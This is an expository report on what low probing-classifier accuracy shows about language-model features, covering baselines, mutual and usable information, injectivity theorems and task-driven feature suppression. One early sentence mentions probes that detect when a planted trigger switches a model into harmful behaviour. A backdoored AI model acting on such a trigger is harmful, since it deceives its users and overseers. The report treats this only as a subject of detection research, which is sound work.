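# Does low probing accuracy show that a model lacks a feature? Encoding, task relevance and use

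## What a probe is, and what a low score is taken to show

A neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer represents the input as a long list of numbers, called activations. A language model has one such list at each layer for every token (a word or part of a word) in its text. The numbers aren't labeled, so a researcher who wants to know whether they contain particular information, such as the tense of a sentence, can train a small classifier to predict it from the numbers alone. This classifier is called a probe. This report uses "feature" for what a probe predicts, which papers also call a property, concept or variable.

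*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the method to 2015 research on word embeddings, the vectors that represent words in a language system. Researchers soon applied it to translation systems, sentence encoders and vision models, and some now use it for safety. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, describes simple probes that detect when a planted trigger has switched a model into harmful behaviour.

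Much of the criticism of probing has been about whether a high score shows that the probe read the feature from the model rather than learning it independently, and whether the model uses the feature. A low score is also hard to interpret, because concluding that the model lacks the feature requires two assumptions that the score does not test. One of them depends on the task the model was doing.

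### A small probing study

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) studies networks trained for natural language inference. In this main task, a network reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the network also registers the tense of a sentence's main verb, past or present.

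The researcher first freezes the network's weights, so that the probe can only read what is already there, and then chooses which activations to probe. One of the networks in the study reads a sentence word by word, and the researcher can save its internal state at the last word as a single vector for the whole sentence. A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, offers more options because every layer has its own activations at every token.

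The researcher then labels each saved vector "past" or "present" and trains the probe on some of them. A linear probe computes ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the vector of activations, W and b are the numbers that training adjusts, and g turns the result into a prediction. Ravichander and colleagues used a slightly larger probe, with one hidden layer of 200 units. The researcher scores the probe on sentences left out of training. The study let no word that reveals the tense appear in both the training and the test sentences, since otherwise a probe could memorise that "walked" is past. For a network that used the last word's state, the probe got the tense right 80.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

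Current studies use the same method on larger models. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) takes the vector from the last token of a programming prompt, before the model has written anything, and probes it for whether the model's first attempt will pass its tests. The score is an AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random passing case above a random failing one, so guessing gives 0.5. The probe reached 0.881. Prompt length alone gave 0.657, which is a fairer baseline than 0.5.

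### What a score is read against

The simplest baseline is chance, which is one half for two equally common classes and one sixth for six. When the classes are uneven, a better baseline is the accuracy from always predicting the most common class. If 62% of the machines in a test set are healthy, a probe that always predicts "healthy" scores 62%, so a score of 60% is below this baseline even though it is above 50%.

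A harder comparison runs the same probe on a network with the same architecture but random, untrained weights. Random layers scramble an input without destroying much of the information in it, so a probe can often recover a good deal. *FactoryBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about industrial robots, includes a probing study that shows how much the choice of baseline matters. The study probes Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, for whether a robot has a fault and which of six faults it has. It covers every layer and two ways of reading the prompt, and it picks the best layer by cross-validation on the training data to avoid simply reporting the highest of 37 test scores.

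| Accuracy | Is there a fault? | Which fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Probe on simple statistics of the sensor signal | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| Probe on an untrained network | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| Probe on Qwen3-4B | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-4B's own answers | 0.37 | 0.13 |

A null result is a probe score no better than the relevant baseline, and its meaning depends on which baseline is used. A score at chance suggests that the activations don't hold the feature. A score that only matches the untrained network's suggests that training added nothing the probe can detect, but the activations may still hold quite a lot of information about the feature. The probe for the type of fault is an example of the second case. It scores well above chance, but it averages 0.45 over three random seeds on both the trained and untrained networks.

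In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang proposed checking the probe itself by training it on random labels for the words. The probe can succeed at this control task only by memorising. Its selectivity is its accuracy on the real feature minus its accuracy on the control task. On part-of-speech tagging, a probe on one layer of ELMo, an early pretrained language model, was about as accurate as a probe on a random representation but much more selective.

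A feature can also be predictable from the text without the model's activations. *Before the Choice* (2026) tests whether activations reveal the option that a language model did not choose. A baseline without access to activations, using seven features of the text and the model's observed choice, reached a paired accuracy of 0.195, against 0.020 for the probe. Belinkov adds an upper reference point, the accuracy of a separate model trained to predict the feature directly from the input. This is especially useful when a probe scores low, because if the best available model can barely predict the feature either, the labels or the inputs may be at fault.

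### Encoded, decodable, relevant, used

Papers on probing slide easily between four claims about a feature.

A feature is *encoded* if the activations carry information about it, whether or not any particular probe can read that information. Formally, the mutual information I(Z; H) between the feature Z and the activations H is above zero, so knowing H reduces uncertainty about Z.

A feature is *decodable* if a stated family of probes can read it from the activations. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) defines this exactly for linear probes. For a given layer and set of inputs, a model represents a feature y linearly if some W and b keep the average error E[ℓ(Wh(x) + b, y(x))] at or below a chosen tolerance ε. Whether a feature meets this definition may therefore depend on the model, layer, inputs and tolerance chosen.

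A feature is *relevant* if knowing it helps with the main task. Relevance depends on the task and its data, so a researcher can often determine it without examining the model.

*Used* means that the model's output depends on its encoding of the feature. No probing score establishes this. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes probing as measuring "information availability in a representation, not causal use".

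A feature can have any one of these properties without the next. Lee and colleagues describe a case from OthelloGPT, a network trained on move records of the board game Othello. Linear probes were only 62–75% accurate at classifying a stone as black or white, but reached 99% at classifying whether it belonged to the player about to move. A stone's colour can be worked out from that ownership and whose turn it is, so if the activations also encode whose turn it is, they encode colour in a form that a linear probe reads poorly.

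For decodable without relevant, go back to tense. Ravichander and colleagues trained some networks only on sentence pairs whose main verbs were all in the past. Tense never varied, so it could not help with the main task. A probe still recovered it with 78.4% accuracy, against 80.4% for the matching network trained on an equal amount of ordinary data. (The networks started from pretrained word embeddings, which supply a good part of this.)

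*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) gives an example of a feature that is relevant to a task but not used in the model's answers. A version of Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters answered YES to all 1,200 questions in a validity test, though NO was correct for half of them. Validity is relevant because the questions ask about it, and a probe on the activations separated valid from invalid cases with an AUC of 0.964. Since the answers never changed, they could not have depended on validity. The separation between relevance and use is not perfectly clean, since negating the question produced a few NO answers, mostly incorrect.

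*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ye, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap for Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model. Probes recovered the nesting depth of a bracket sequence with 82.0% accuracy, while the model got 0.0% on the bracket task. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reasoning text the model reads states the depth at each step, and the probe may only be recovering a number from that text.

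### The argument from a low score

With those terms in hand, the inference from a failed probe to a missing feature runs as follows.

1. The probe scores near chance.
2. If the activations held the feature, this probe would have found it.
3. So the activations do not hold it.
4. If the model had the feature, these activations would hold it.
5. So the model lacks it.

Line 5 follows from lines 1, 2 and 4, but the experiment establishes only line 1. The other two are assumptions. Line 2, the probe premise, is about the probe, and line 4, the model premise, is about the model and the place where the researcher looked.

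The probe premise fails when the probe is too simple for the form the feature takes, when it has too few examples, or when the experiment's design prevents it from detecting the feature. The last of these happened in *Before the Choice*. Its first probe failed to beat the baselines, and a follow-up showed that fixed keys in the set-up had made the probe insensitive to the identity of the labels, so it would have failed whatever the activations contained.

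The model premise can fail because the researcher read the wrong layer or token. It can also fail because the task gave the model no reason to compute the feature on these inputs, or to carry it as far as the probed layer. This is where task relevance does most of its damage. (It may do a little to the probe premise too, if a barely needed feature survives so faintly that a probe needs far more examples to pick it up.)

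Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, isolates the effect in small four-layer networks that read sequences of brackets. One group learned to predict the type of the innermost open bracket, and another learned to predict the nesting depth on the same inputs. Jiang then probed both groups for bracket type at the same positions. At the third layer of the transformers, a linear probe scored .961 in the group trained to predict bracket type and .543 in the group trained to predict exact depth, where chance was .5. A nonlinear probe recovered nothing extra from the depth-trained networks. The probe could therefore detect bracket type when it was present, and the difference between the groups was whether their task required it.

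A reader may conclude from the .543 that bracket type is probably missing, or nearly so, from that layer of that network. It doesn't follow that transformers of this size are unable to track bracket type, since the first group does track it. How bad the inference is therefore depends partly on what "lacks" means in line 5. Irrelevance to the task also doesn't reliably remove a feature. Tense stayed readable in networks that didn't need it, and Jiang's contrast did not reproduce in models with 1.4 billion parameters. A researcher therefore can't tell whether a feature is gone just from knowing that the task doesn't need it.

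The model premise often goes unstated, I suspect because of how researchers choose features. Ravichander and colleagues note that researchers typically pick features that seem relevant to the main task. If a model performs well on a task that requires the feature, then the model must hold it somewhere, and researchers only need to defend their assumption about where. They lose that support when they pick a feature for another reason, such as wanting to track it for safety monitoring.

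### How papers word the inference

Belinkov gives two early formulations. Hupkes and colleagues wrote in 2018 that "low accuracy suggests this information is not represented in the hidden state", which is line 3 qualified only by "suggests". In 2017, Adi and colleagues concluded that a feature no classifier can predict is not encoded, then revised this to "not encoded in a useful way", given how the representation is likely to be used later. The revision takes purpose into account, but that purpose is the later use of the vectors rather than the task the model was trained on.

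Recent papers mostly treat low probing accuracy as a sign that either the model lacks the information or the probe cannot extract it. In their November 2026 review, Barez and colleagues write of the probed information that "low accuracy suggests it is absent or the probe is not expressive enough". In February 2026, Ye and colleagues wrote that low accuracy suggests the information "is either not captured or is not linearly accessible". Neither passage names task relevance as a reason why the information might be missing.

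The omission matters little for Ye and colleagues, because they describe their probes as tests for "task-relevant information" and chose features from the steps of the task itself. It matters more for Barez and colleagues, whose general guidance could be applied to features that aren't relevant to the task. A table in the same chapter lists concluding from low accuracy that a model does not encode a property as an inappropriate use of probing. The sentence on its own therefore gives a looser rule than the one the review endorses.

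*Excess Separability* (2026), on detecting whether test questions leaked into a model's training data, calls a negative result "weak evidence of absence" that shows only a lack of linear decodability "at the chosen extraction point". The feature might still be at another layer or token, so the result doesn't show that the model lacks it. This caveat doesn't address whether the task required the feature. Some recent work still treats a low score as a sign of absence. *Cosine Misleads* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, finds selectivity under 10% at one position and treats this as consistent with the position carrying "no answer-specific structure".

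The probing study in *FactoryBench* states its finding on fault type more strongly in its takeaway than in its section on scope. The scope section says only that "the model does not linearly represent this beyond random features" and explicitly declines to say that the information is absent. The takeaway, a paragraph earlier, refers to "the absence of a learned representation" and recommends better representation learning as part of the solution. That recommendation depends on something close to line 5. Some of the benchmark's prompts ask for a diagnosis and others for different things, such as a joint's position a tenth of a second later, but the study doesn't break down its results by question. So a reader can't tell whether fault type was any easier to decode when it was relevant to the question Qwen3-4B was asked.

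## What "absent" can mean

The argument from a low score ends with "the model lacks the feature", and people use that sentence for at least five different claims. Take *FactoryBench*. Someone who reads its probing study and concludes that Qwen3-4B lacks the type of robot fault could mean any of these:

1. The activations carry no information about the type of fault.
2. They carry it, but in a form that this family of probes can't read.
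3. It is missing at the layer or token that the researcher probed, but present at another.
4. The model doesn't work out the type of fault on these prompts, but would if the task asked for it.
5. The model can't work it out at all.

A researcher can investigate whether the information is there, and in what form, by studying one set of vectors. To find out whether the feature is somewhere else, they have to probe the rest of the network on the same input. Whether the model would or could compute the feature depends on the weights and can't be determined from one set of prompts.

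A single null result is compatible with any of the five claims. It could also occur if all five were false, because the sample may have been too small. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (Su and Zhang, 2026) treats an inadequate sample as a fact about the experiment rather than the representation.

### Mutual information

The least a researcher can ask of activations is that they carry some trace of the feature. Information theory makes this exact. The entropy of a feature Z measures how uncertain someone is about it before seeing anything:

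Ent(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

A feature that is present in half of all inputs has an entropy of 1 bit. (Textbooks write entropy as H, which would clash with the H for activations.) The conditional entropy Ent(Z | H) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, after seeing the activations. Mutual information is the difference:

I(Z; H) = Ent(Z) − Ent(Z | H)

The mutual information between the activations and the feature is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are statistically independent. Any dependence counts, however complex, because the definition doesn't limit how the feature is decoded from the activations.

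Nobody can compute this directly for a real model, since the true probabilities are unknown. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, proposed that probing is a way of estimating it. A probe q gives each possible value of the feature a probability, and its cross-entropy CE(q) is the average of −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true value. This can't fall below the conditional entropy, so

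I(Z; H) ≥ Ent(Z) − CE(q)

A good probe raises this lower bound. A probe at chance has a cross-entropy of about Ent(Z), so the bound becomes I(Z; H) ≥ 0, which always holds. A null result therefore sets no upper limit on the information about Z in the activations.

On this view, the best probe is the most accurate one, whatever its size, because it gives the tightest bound. Pimentel and colleagues therefore rejected the usual preference for simple probes. They also rejected the worry behind Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, that a probe might learn the task itself when the activations don't encode the answer, because the two cases are no different if the aim is to measure information.

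Their own experiments show how much a strong probe can still miss. They measured how much BERT, an early transformer language model, reduces uncertainty about words' parts of speech in eleven languages. They compared it with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. BERT's vector for a word in a sentence should identify the word, so it can't hold less information than the fastText vector. Yet in Turkish, where the tags had 3.03 bits of entropy, the BERT probe left 0.36 bits of uncertainty and the fastText probe only 0.23. BERT's estimated gain over fastText was also slightly negative in five other languages. Pimentel and colleagues had these shortfalls even though they trained 50 probes for each estimate and kept the best, and they attributed them to probes learning from finite data.

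A second fact, the *data-processing inequality*, limits what a network can do to information. If later activations are a function t of earlier ones, then

I(Z; t(H)) ≤ I(Z; H)

Computation can lose information about a feature but can't add any. In a transformer, this applies to a layer's vectors as a whole. A single token's vector can gain information from layer to layer, because attention brings it in from other tokens.

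Now suppose that no two inputs ever give the same activations. Then the activations H determine the input X, so they carry exactly as much information about any feature Z as the input does, and the inequality becomes an equality, I(Z; H) = I(Z; X). Pimentel and colleagues drew this conclusion for BERT. They assumed that its vectors are unique, reasoning that there are only countably many sentences but a continuum of possible vectors, and they ignored computer rounding. On their account, a perfect probe offers "insights about language and not about the actual representations".

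### Do different prompts ever give the same activations?

For decoder-only transformers, the left-to-right design behind most current language models, that assumption became a theorem in October 2025. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that different prompts almost surely give different vectors at the last token. Write r(s; θ) for the final vector at the last token of prompt s, in a model with weights θ. With probability one over the random starting weights,

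s ≠ s′ ⟹ r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

and this remains true after any finite number of training steps.

The proof takes a single pair of prompts and treats the squared distance between their vectors, d(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖², as a function of the weights. A transformer's parts (matrix products, softmax, normalisation, smooth activation functions) are real-analytic, meaning that a power series reproduces them exactly near any point. Combining such parts gives another real-analytic function, so d is real-analytic too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. The proof therefore needs only one setting of the weights that separates the two prompts. If they differ in their last token, weights that pass its embedding straight through separate them. If they differ only earlier, one attention head can attend almost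 entirely to the first mismatch and copy it to the end.

The weights that make these two prompts collide therefore form a set with no volume, so random initialisation has zero probability of landing in it. There are finitely many prompts up to a fixed length, so combining the sets for every pair still gives a set with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues show that training can't steer the weights into it either, because a gradient step can stretch or bend a region of weight space but can't flatten a region with volume into one without.

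The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary and context length, smooth activation functions and exact arithmetic. All 18 language models that Nikolaou and colleagues surveyed have smooth activ functions, but real models don't use exact arithmetic. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) extended the result to every layer but excluded gradient clipping and low-precision updates, which are both common in practice. The theorem is therefore a good reason to expect no collisions in a real model, but confirming this takes tests.

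Nikolaou and colleagues sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and code, and compared the last-token vectors of every pair, about 5 billion in all. They counted two vectors as colliding if they were within one millionth of each other, and found no collisions in any model or layer. At the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.62 apart. They then appended every token in the vocabulary to each of the ten prompts with the closest vectors, and found no collisions among the more than 343 billion resulting pairs.

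Coarse rounding can make different prompts collide, meaning that they produce the same activations. In von Strauss's tests on Llama and Qwen models, rounding the activations to 8 bits produced no collisions, but rounding to 4 bits produced 1,713 colliding pairs in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Some unusual prompts come close to colliding even without coarse rounding. In *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) studied prompts that end in a long run of one repeated token. They proved that the change in the last vector from one more repetition shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer, provided that information about position fades with distance. In Gemma 7B, the difference was near the limit of machine precision at about 50 repeated digits.

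This is consistent with the injectivity theorem, which guarantees that the vectors differ, but not by enough for a computer to store the difference. Random samples of Wikipedia and code are also unlikely to contain many such strings. If rounding merges the vectors for 50 ones and 51 ones, the information is gone from that position, and no probe will find it there. This is a real but narrow case of the first kind of absence. Putting a comma after every third digit kept the vectors apart.

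### Why "no information" is nearly always false

A prompt s determines some features, such as the tense of its main verb. For such a feature, Z = g(s) for some function g. If the last vector H determines the prompt, it also determines Z, so Ent(Z | H) = 0 and the mutual information between Z and H is as high as it can be.

The same reasoning applies to any rule g, including whether the number of letters in the prompt is prime, or even the topic of an encrypted message. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a message encrypted with RSA, a standard method, under a known public key. With unlimited computation, anyone could recover the plain text, so the encrypted version has the same mutual information with the topic as the plain one. A language model that couldn't decrypt any of the message would still encode its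 topic in this sense. So would an untrained network, because the theorem holds for random starting weights.

A property that every such feature has in every such network can't be used to compare features or networks. So "the activations carry no information" is a nearly useless reading of a null result for these models. When the prompt fixes the label, that reading is almost certainly false, and a researcher can know this without training a probe. Nikolaou and colleagues write that if a probe fails, "it is not because the information is missing". The result may also extend beyond hidden states. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension to output distributions, in which the model's next-token probabilities would also identify the prompt.

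There are exceptions besides rounding. The prompt may not determine the label. If the sensor readings in a *FactoryBench* prompt fit two types of fault equally well, the activations can't show which one it is, though that is a limit of the data rather than of the model. The probed token may also come before the text that determines the feature. Finally, the theorem doesn't cover the word-by-word sentence encoders in Ravichander and colleagues' study or networks that use ReLU, an activation function with a sharp corner.

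Each of Jiang's bracket sequences, for example, determines the type of its innermost open bracket. If the depth-trained transformers meet the theorem's conditions, their third layer contained full information about bracket type, although Jiang's probes could barely decode it. Mutual information can't capture how these networks differed from the ones trained on bracket type.

### Usable information

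A model's vectors can determine a prompt without making it easy to recover. Nikolaou and colleagues built an algorithm that recovered 20-token prompts from GPT-2 Small without error, in 28 seconds on average, but it needs the vectors at every position of a layer. They left efficient recovery from the last vector alone to future work, even though that vector also determines the prompt. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes the problem as having a single correct answer, where "the difficulty lies in computing it efficiently".

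Xu and colleagues built a measure of information that takes this difficulty into account. It starts with a *predictive family* V, a set of functions that each turn activations into probabilities for the values of the feature. All logistic regressions form one such family, and all networks with one hidden layer of 200 units form another. The family must also be free to ignore the activations: any prediction it can make after seeing them, it can also make without looking. The family's remaining uncertainty is the lowest cross-entropy that any of its members achieves,

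Ent_V(Z | H) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[h](z)]

and Ent_V(Z) is the same quantity when the members see nothing. *Usable information* is the improvement:

I_V(H → Z) = Ent_V(Z) − Ent_V(Z | H)

Usable information is never negative, and is zero when the feature and the activations are independent. It equals mutual information if V contains every possible function, but can be much lower if V is a restricted family. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a highly nonlinear encoding can have high total information and low usable information, which expresses the second kind of absence mathematically. Usable information also treats decodability as a matter of degree.

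Unlike mutual information, usable information can rise as a network computes. In the encryption example, if V is a set of ordinary text classifiers, they can extract almost no information about the topic from the encrypted message but a good deal from the plain text. Decryption therefore raises usable information while leaving mutual information unchanged. A network's layers can likewise raise usable information about a feature that the input contains only implicitly. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this is consistent with the data-processing inequality because the processing creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use.

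Usable information is also easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues bound the error of an estimate from N examples by two terms. One measures how flexible the family is, and the other depends on N and on how extreme the family's predictions can get. Both typically shrink in proportion to 1/√N, so halving the bound takes about four times the data. The bound is larger for a more flexible family. A researcher who gets a null result can try a bigger probe, which can detect the feature in more forms but needs more labelled examples to give a reliable result.

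The measure doesn't specify which family of functions to use, and much of the disagreement about probing is about that choice. If every function is allowed, the answer for a decoder-only transformer is known in advance. Pimentel and colleagues accepted this and recommended that future work study "ease of extraction" instead. They also described the best argument for simple probes, which is that they may show whether information is in a form that later parts of a system can easily use. But a transformer's later layers are nonlinear and can do at least some of what a small nonlinear probe does, so a linear probe's failure doesn't show that the rest of the model can't use the feature.

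### Two bits

For example, let a and b be two independent bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The activations are the pair (a, b), and the feature is whether a differs from b.

The pair settles the feature completely, and the feature has an entropy of 1 bit, so the mutual information is 1 bit. A linear probe gives each case a score s(a, b) = w₁a + w₂b + c. Whatever the weights,

s(0,1) + s(1,0) = s(0,0) + s(1,1)

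To classify all four cases correctly, the probe would have to give positive scores to the two cases on the left, where the bits differ, and scores of zero or below to the two on the right. The two sums then couldn't be equal, so no linear threshold gets all four cases right. A threshold can get three right. For example, predicting "differs" whenever a + b is above one half fails only when both bits are 1.

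Logistic regression, the usual linear probe, does worse. Its average loss over the four cases is the average of ln(1 + eˣ) at x = s(0,0), s(1,1), −s(0,1) and −s(1,0). These four values of x sum to zero and the function curves upwards, so the average loss can't be lower than the function's value at zero, which is ln 2, or 1 bit. The probe reaches that minimum only by setting every weight to zero and predicting one half everywhere. It does equally well without the activations, so the linear usable information is 0.

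(With a finite sample the weights come out slightly off zero. Accuracy on new data can then land near 25%, 50% or 75%, depending on which of the four cases the training sample happened to over-represent. A single run at 75% would look like a finding.)

A nonlinear probe with two hidden units can compute max(0, a + b) − 2·max(0, a + b − 1), which is 1 when the bits a and b differ and 0 when they match.

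If a later layer of the network did the same calculation and stored the answer in a separate coordinate, the linear probe would succeed at that layer, although the mutual information would be unchanged. If the network instead dropped b, the bits would differ half the time whatever the value of a, so no probe of any size could beat chance.

| The activations hold | Mutual information | Linear usable information | Best linear threshold | Small nonlinear probe |
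|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 1 bit | 0 bits | 75% | 100% |
| a, b and the answer | 1 bit | 1 bit | 100% | 100% |
| a only | 0 bits | 0 bits | 50% | 50% |

A logistic regression gets the same null result for the first and last rows, even though the network has all the information it needs to compute the feature in the first row and can't recover the feature in the last unless b is still available at another token.

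Which features are easy to read depends on how the network stores the bits. Wu (2026), in *Representational Acquisition Under Bounded Resources*, points out that replacing two bits, *a* and *b*, with their XOR (whether they differ) and *b* preserves all the information but changes how hard it is to read *a*. A linear probe could then easily read whether the bits differ, but would fail on *a*, which it could easily read before. A null result for one feature may therefore occur because the network's encoding makes another feature easier to read.

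The last row of the table is an idealisation for transformers, because the injectivity theorem implies that a trained transformer would almost surely not drop b exactly. It could still shrink b to a ten-thousandth of its former size. The mutual information would remain 1 bit in exact arithmetic, but a probe with limits on its weights, or one given rounded activations, would perform much as if b were gone.

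Activations can also keep only part of the information about a feature. Su and Zhang give the example of a number M, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, where the activations hold only M². They use it to show that a feature can be encoded without being decodable, but it is better described as partial loss, because squaring M preserves its size and destroys its sign. Even a perfect regression probe for M would have no lower squared error than always guessing zero, but a probe for the size of M would succeed.

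### Missing here, not computed, or out of reach

The other three kinds of absence depend on where and when the researcher looked. In a decoder-only transformer, the vector at a token depends only on the text up to that token. If a appears at the third token and b at the tenth, the vectors in between can hold a but not b. A probe of any family will be at chance at the fifth token, but this isn't evidence that the model as a whole lacks the feature. At the tenth token, attention can bring a and b together. Even there, a linear probe may fail at a layer that holds only the two bits and succeed a few layers later. A null result therefore applies only to the layer and token probed, and searching over layers at a single badly chosen token doesn't broaden it much.

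Now suppose two kinds of prompt contain the same bits, a and b, but ask different questions. One asks for the value of a, and the other asks whether a and b differ. A network could keep the two bits unchanged in the first case and compute the comparison only in the second. A linear probe for the comparison would then fail at every layer on the first kind of prompt, even though the same weights can compute it. To detect this, a researcher has to compare usable information under the two questions, and *FactoryBench* does not include that breakdown.

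Mutual information does not detect this kind of absence, because a model that keeps its whole prompt has the information under both questions. The model puts that information in a readable form under only one of them.

"The model can't compute it" is the strongest of the five claims. It can mean that these trained weights won't produce the feature on any prompt, or that no training could make this architecture produce it. The networks that Jiang trained on bracket type rule out the second meaning but not the first, because the depth-trained weights might produce bracket type on some other input.

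Claims about an architecture need evidence other than probing results, such as a mathematical argument. Barbero and colleagues prove that a transformer with neither position information nor left-to-right masking can't count the tokens in its input. Attention takes weighted averages, and the average of three identical vectors is the same as the average of four, so the model can't distinguish three copies of a token from four. They also argue that the collapse they found with repeated digits, combined with finite precision, makes counting impossible in some situations for ordinary decoder-only models.

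A model may be unable to compute a feature even though its activations contain information about it, as the encrypted message shows. A model that can compute the feature may also have no information about it at a particular token, if the deciding word comes later. A researcher who reports that a model "lacks" a feature should therefore name the layer, the token, the family of probes and the prompts, so that readers can tell which claim the low score is supposed to support.

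## What training does to features the task does not need

The model premise, that a model with the feature would hold it in the probed activations, can be false when the task doesn't need the feature. Researchers can rarely tell which features an ordinary task needs, so in several studies they trained networks on data they had constructed so that they knew which features would help.

### Shape, texture and colour

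In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) generated images of single objects whose shape, texture and colour varied independently. They trained each network to classify the objects by one of these features, with seven possible answers, which made the other two features irrelevant. They then froze the network and trained linear probes for all three features on its upper layers. A second set of images showed large letters made of small copies of another letter, and a network had to name either the large letter or the small one.

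Probes could read much of this information before any training. In an untrained AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, a probe on the last convolutional layer identified colour perfectly, shape less well and texture least well. Probes on the same layer identified both the large and the small letter more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% for guessing.

Training made the feature the network had to name easier to read, unless it was already at ceiling. The other features became harder to read than in the untrained network, but linear probes for them still beat chance. Hermann and Lampinen describe these features as partially suppressed. If the untrained network is the baseline, their scores are null results, even though the probes can still read some information about them.

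Features also became harder for probes to read across AlexNet's last layers, both before and after training. Those layers were narrow, with only 29 units each in the networks for coloured shapes, and Hermann and Lampinen left the effect of width to later work. *Geometry of naturalistic object representations in recurrent neural network models* (2024) reports a similar pattern in recurrent networks that have to remember objects from a sequence of images. Probes read both relevant and irrelevant features well as the network took in an object, but the relevant ones were more robust.

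Training can also make a predictive feature less readable when another feature makes it redundant. When shape and colour both predicted the label perfectly, the networks favoured colour, and shape became less readable than it had been before training in two of AlexNet's layers. Hermann and Lampinen also tested features that were imperfectly correlated with a perfect predictor. These were generally no more readable after training than before, and became slightly more readable only when the two features matched 90% of the time.

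### An easy rule and a hard one

An untrained network's outputs already carry a good deal of information about colour and shape, so Hermann and Lampinen used strings of 32 bits to study a feature that a network has to compute. The first 16 bits held an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract. The other 16 held a hard one, the XOR of two bits, as in the two-bit example. The hard feature agreed with the label 90% of the time throughout, while the easy feature's agreement ranged from 50%, where it did not predict the label, to 100%. To find out which feature a network relied on, they tested it on data where only one feature still predicted the label.

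Probes on the last hidden layer decoded the easy feature fairly accurately even when it predicted nothing, but they decoded the hard feature reliably only when the network relied on it.

The networks gave up on the hard feature surprisingly early. When the easy feature was right 80% of the time, they preferred it to the hard one, although following the hard one would have made them right 90% of the time. So the hard feature was missing from some networks that would have done better with it, and irrelevance can't explain its absence there. (The networks trained on only 256 examples, which probably made the hard rule harder still.)

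Hermann and Lampinen tested whether the linear probe was too weak by training a nonlinear probe with 64 hidden units on more data (2,048 examples). The nonlinear probe did only slightly better than a linear probe trained on the same examples, and its accuracy on the hard feature also dropped sharply as the easy feature became more predictive.

Yet the raw material was still there. Probes could recover a single input bit from either half of the string with about 80% accuracy, even when the feature from that half predicted nothing. It may seem that a nonlinear probe should be able to recover two such bits and compare them, but the errors compound. Suppose a probe recovers each of k bits with accuracy p, and its errors on different bits are independent. If it combines its guesses to say whether an odd number of the bits are 1, its accuracy is

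½ [1 + (2p − 1)^k]

With p = 0.8, this gives 68% for two bits (the XOR case) and 56% for four. Hermann and Lampinen don't make this calculation, and it assumes independent errors, but it may explain why partial suppression can be mild for an input bit and severe for anything that depends on several bits.

The two features also differed in how well a probe could read them before training. In one set of runs, the easy feature agreed with the label 65% of the time and the hard one 90%. Before training, a probe could read the easy feature with about 75% accuracy and the hard one only at chance. The networks learned the easy feature first, and probe accuracy for it rose sharply. As they learned the hard feature, they partly lost the easy one, and its probe accuracy fell but stayed above chance.

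### Holding a linguistic feature constant

Ravichander and colleagues got a result that looks quite different, because the irrelevant features in their language networks barely faded. The past-tense sentence pairs described earlier are an example of what they call a control dataset, in which the feature never varies and so can't help with the main task.

They made three control datasets from MultiNLI, a collection of about 393,000 sentence pairs for natural language inference. Besides the one for tense, one had only singular main-clause subjects and another had only singular direct objects. The smallest had 43,178 training pairs. The comparison networks trained on same-sized random samples of the ordinary data. The probes then had to classify sentences with both values of the feature.

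They did this with four kinds of sentence encoder. One adds up the vectors of a sentence's words, and the other three read the sentence word by word and summarise their internal states in different ways. These are the probing accuracies for the encoder that averages its states:

| Feature | Pretrained word vectors, ordinary data | Pretrained word vectors, control data | Random word vectors, ordinary data | Random word vectors, control data |
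|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% | 63.8% | 63.1% |
| Subject number | 79.5% | 78.8% | 68.5% | 69.1% |
| Object number | 76.1% | 75.5% | 63.9% | 63.8% |

With pretrained word vectors, the control networks scored lower in ten of the twelve encoder-feature comparisons, but the average difference was only 0.8 points and the largest was 2.6. Irrelevance to the task may have weakened the features slightly, but it did not come close to removing them.

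Much of what the probes detected came from the pretrained word vectors, which had been trained on other text before the main task. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell to between 61% and 64% across the four encoders, on both ordinary and control data, compared with 50% for guessing. The control networks now scored higher in five of the twelve comparisons, and no comparison differed by more than two points. Probing a network with pretrained parts therefore means probing the results of two tasks, and a feature can be irrelevant to one but useful for the other.

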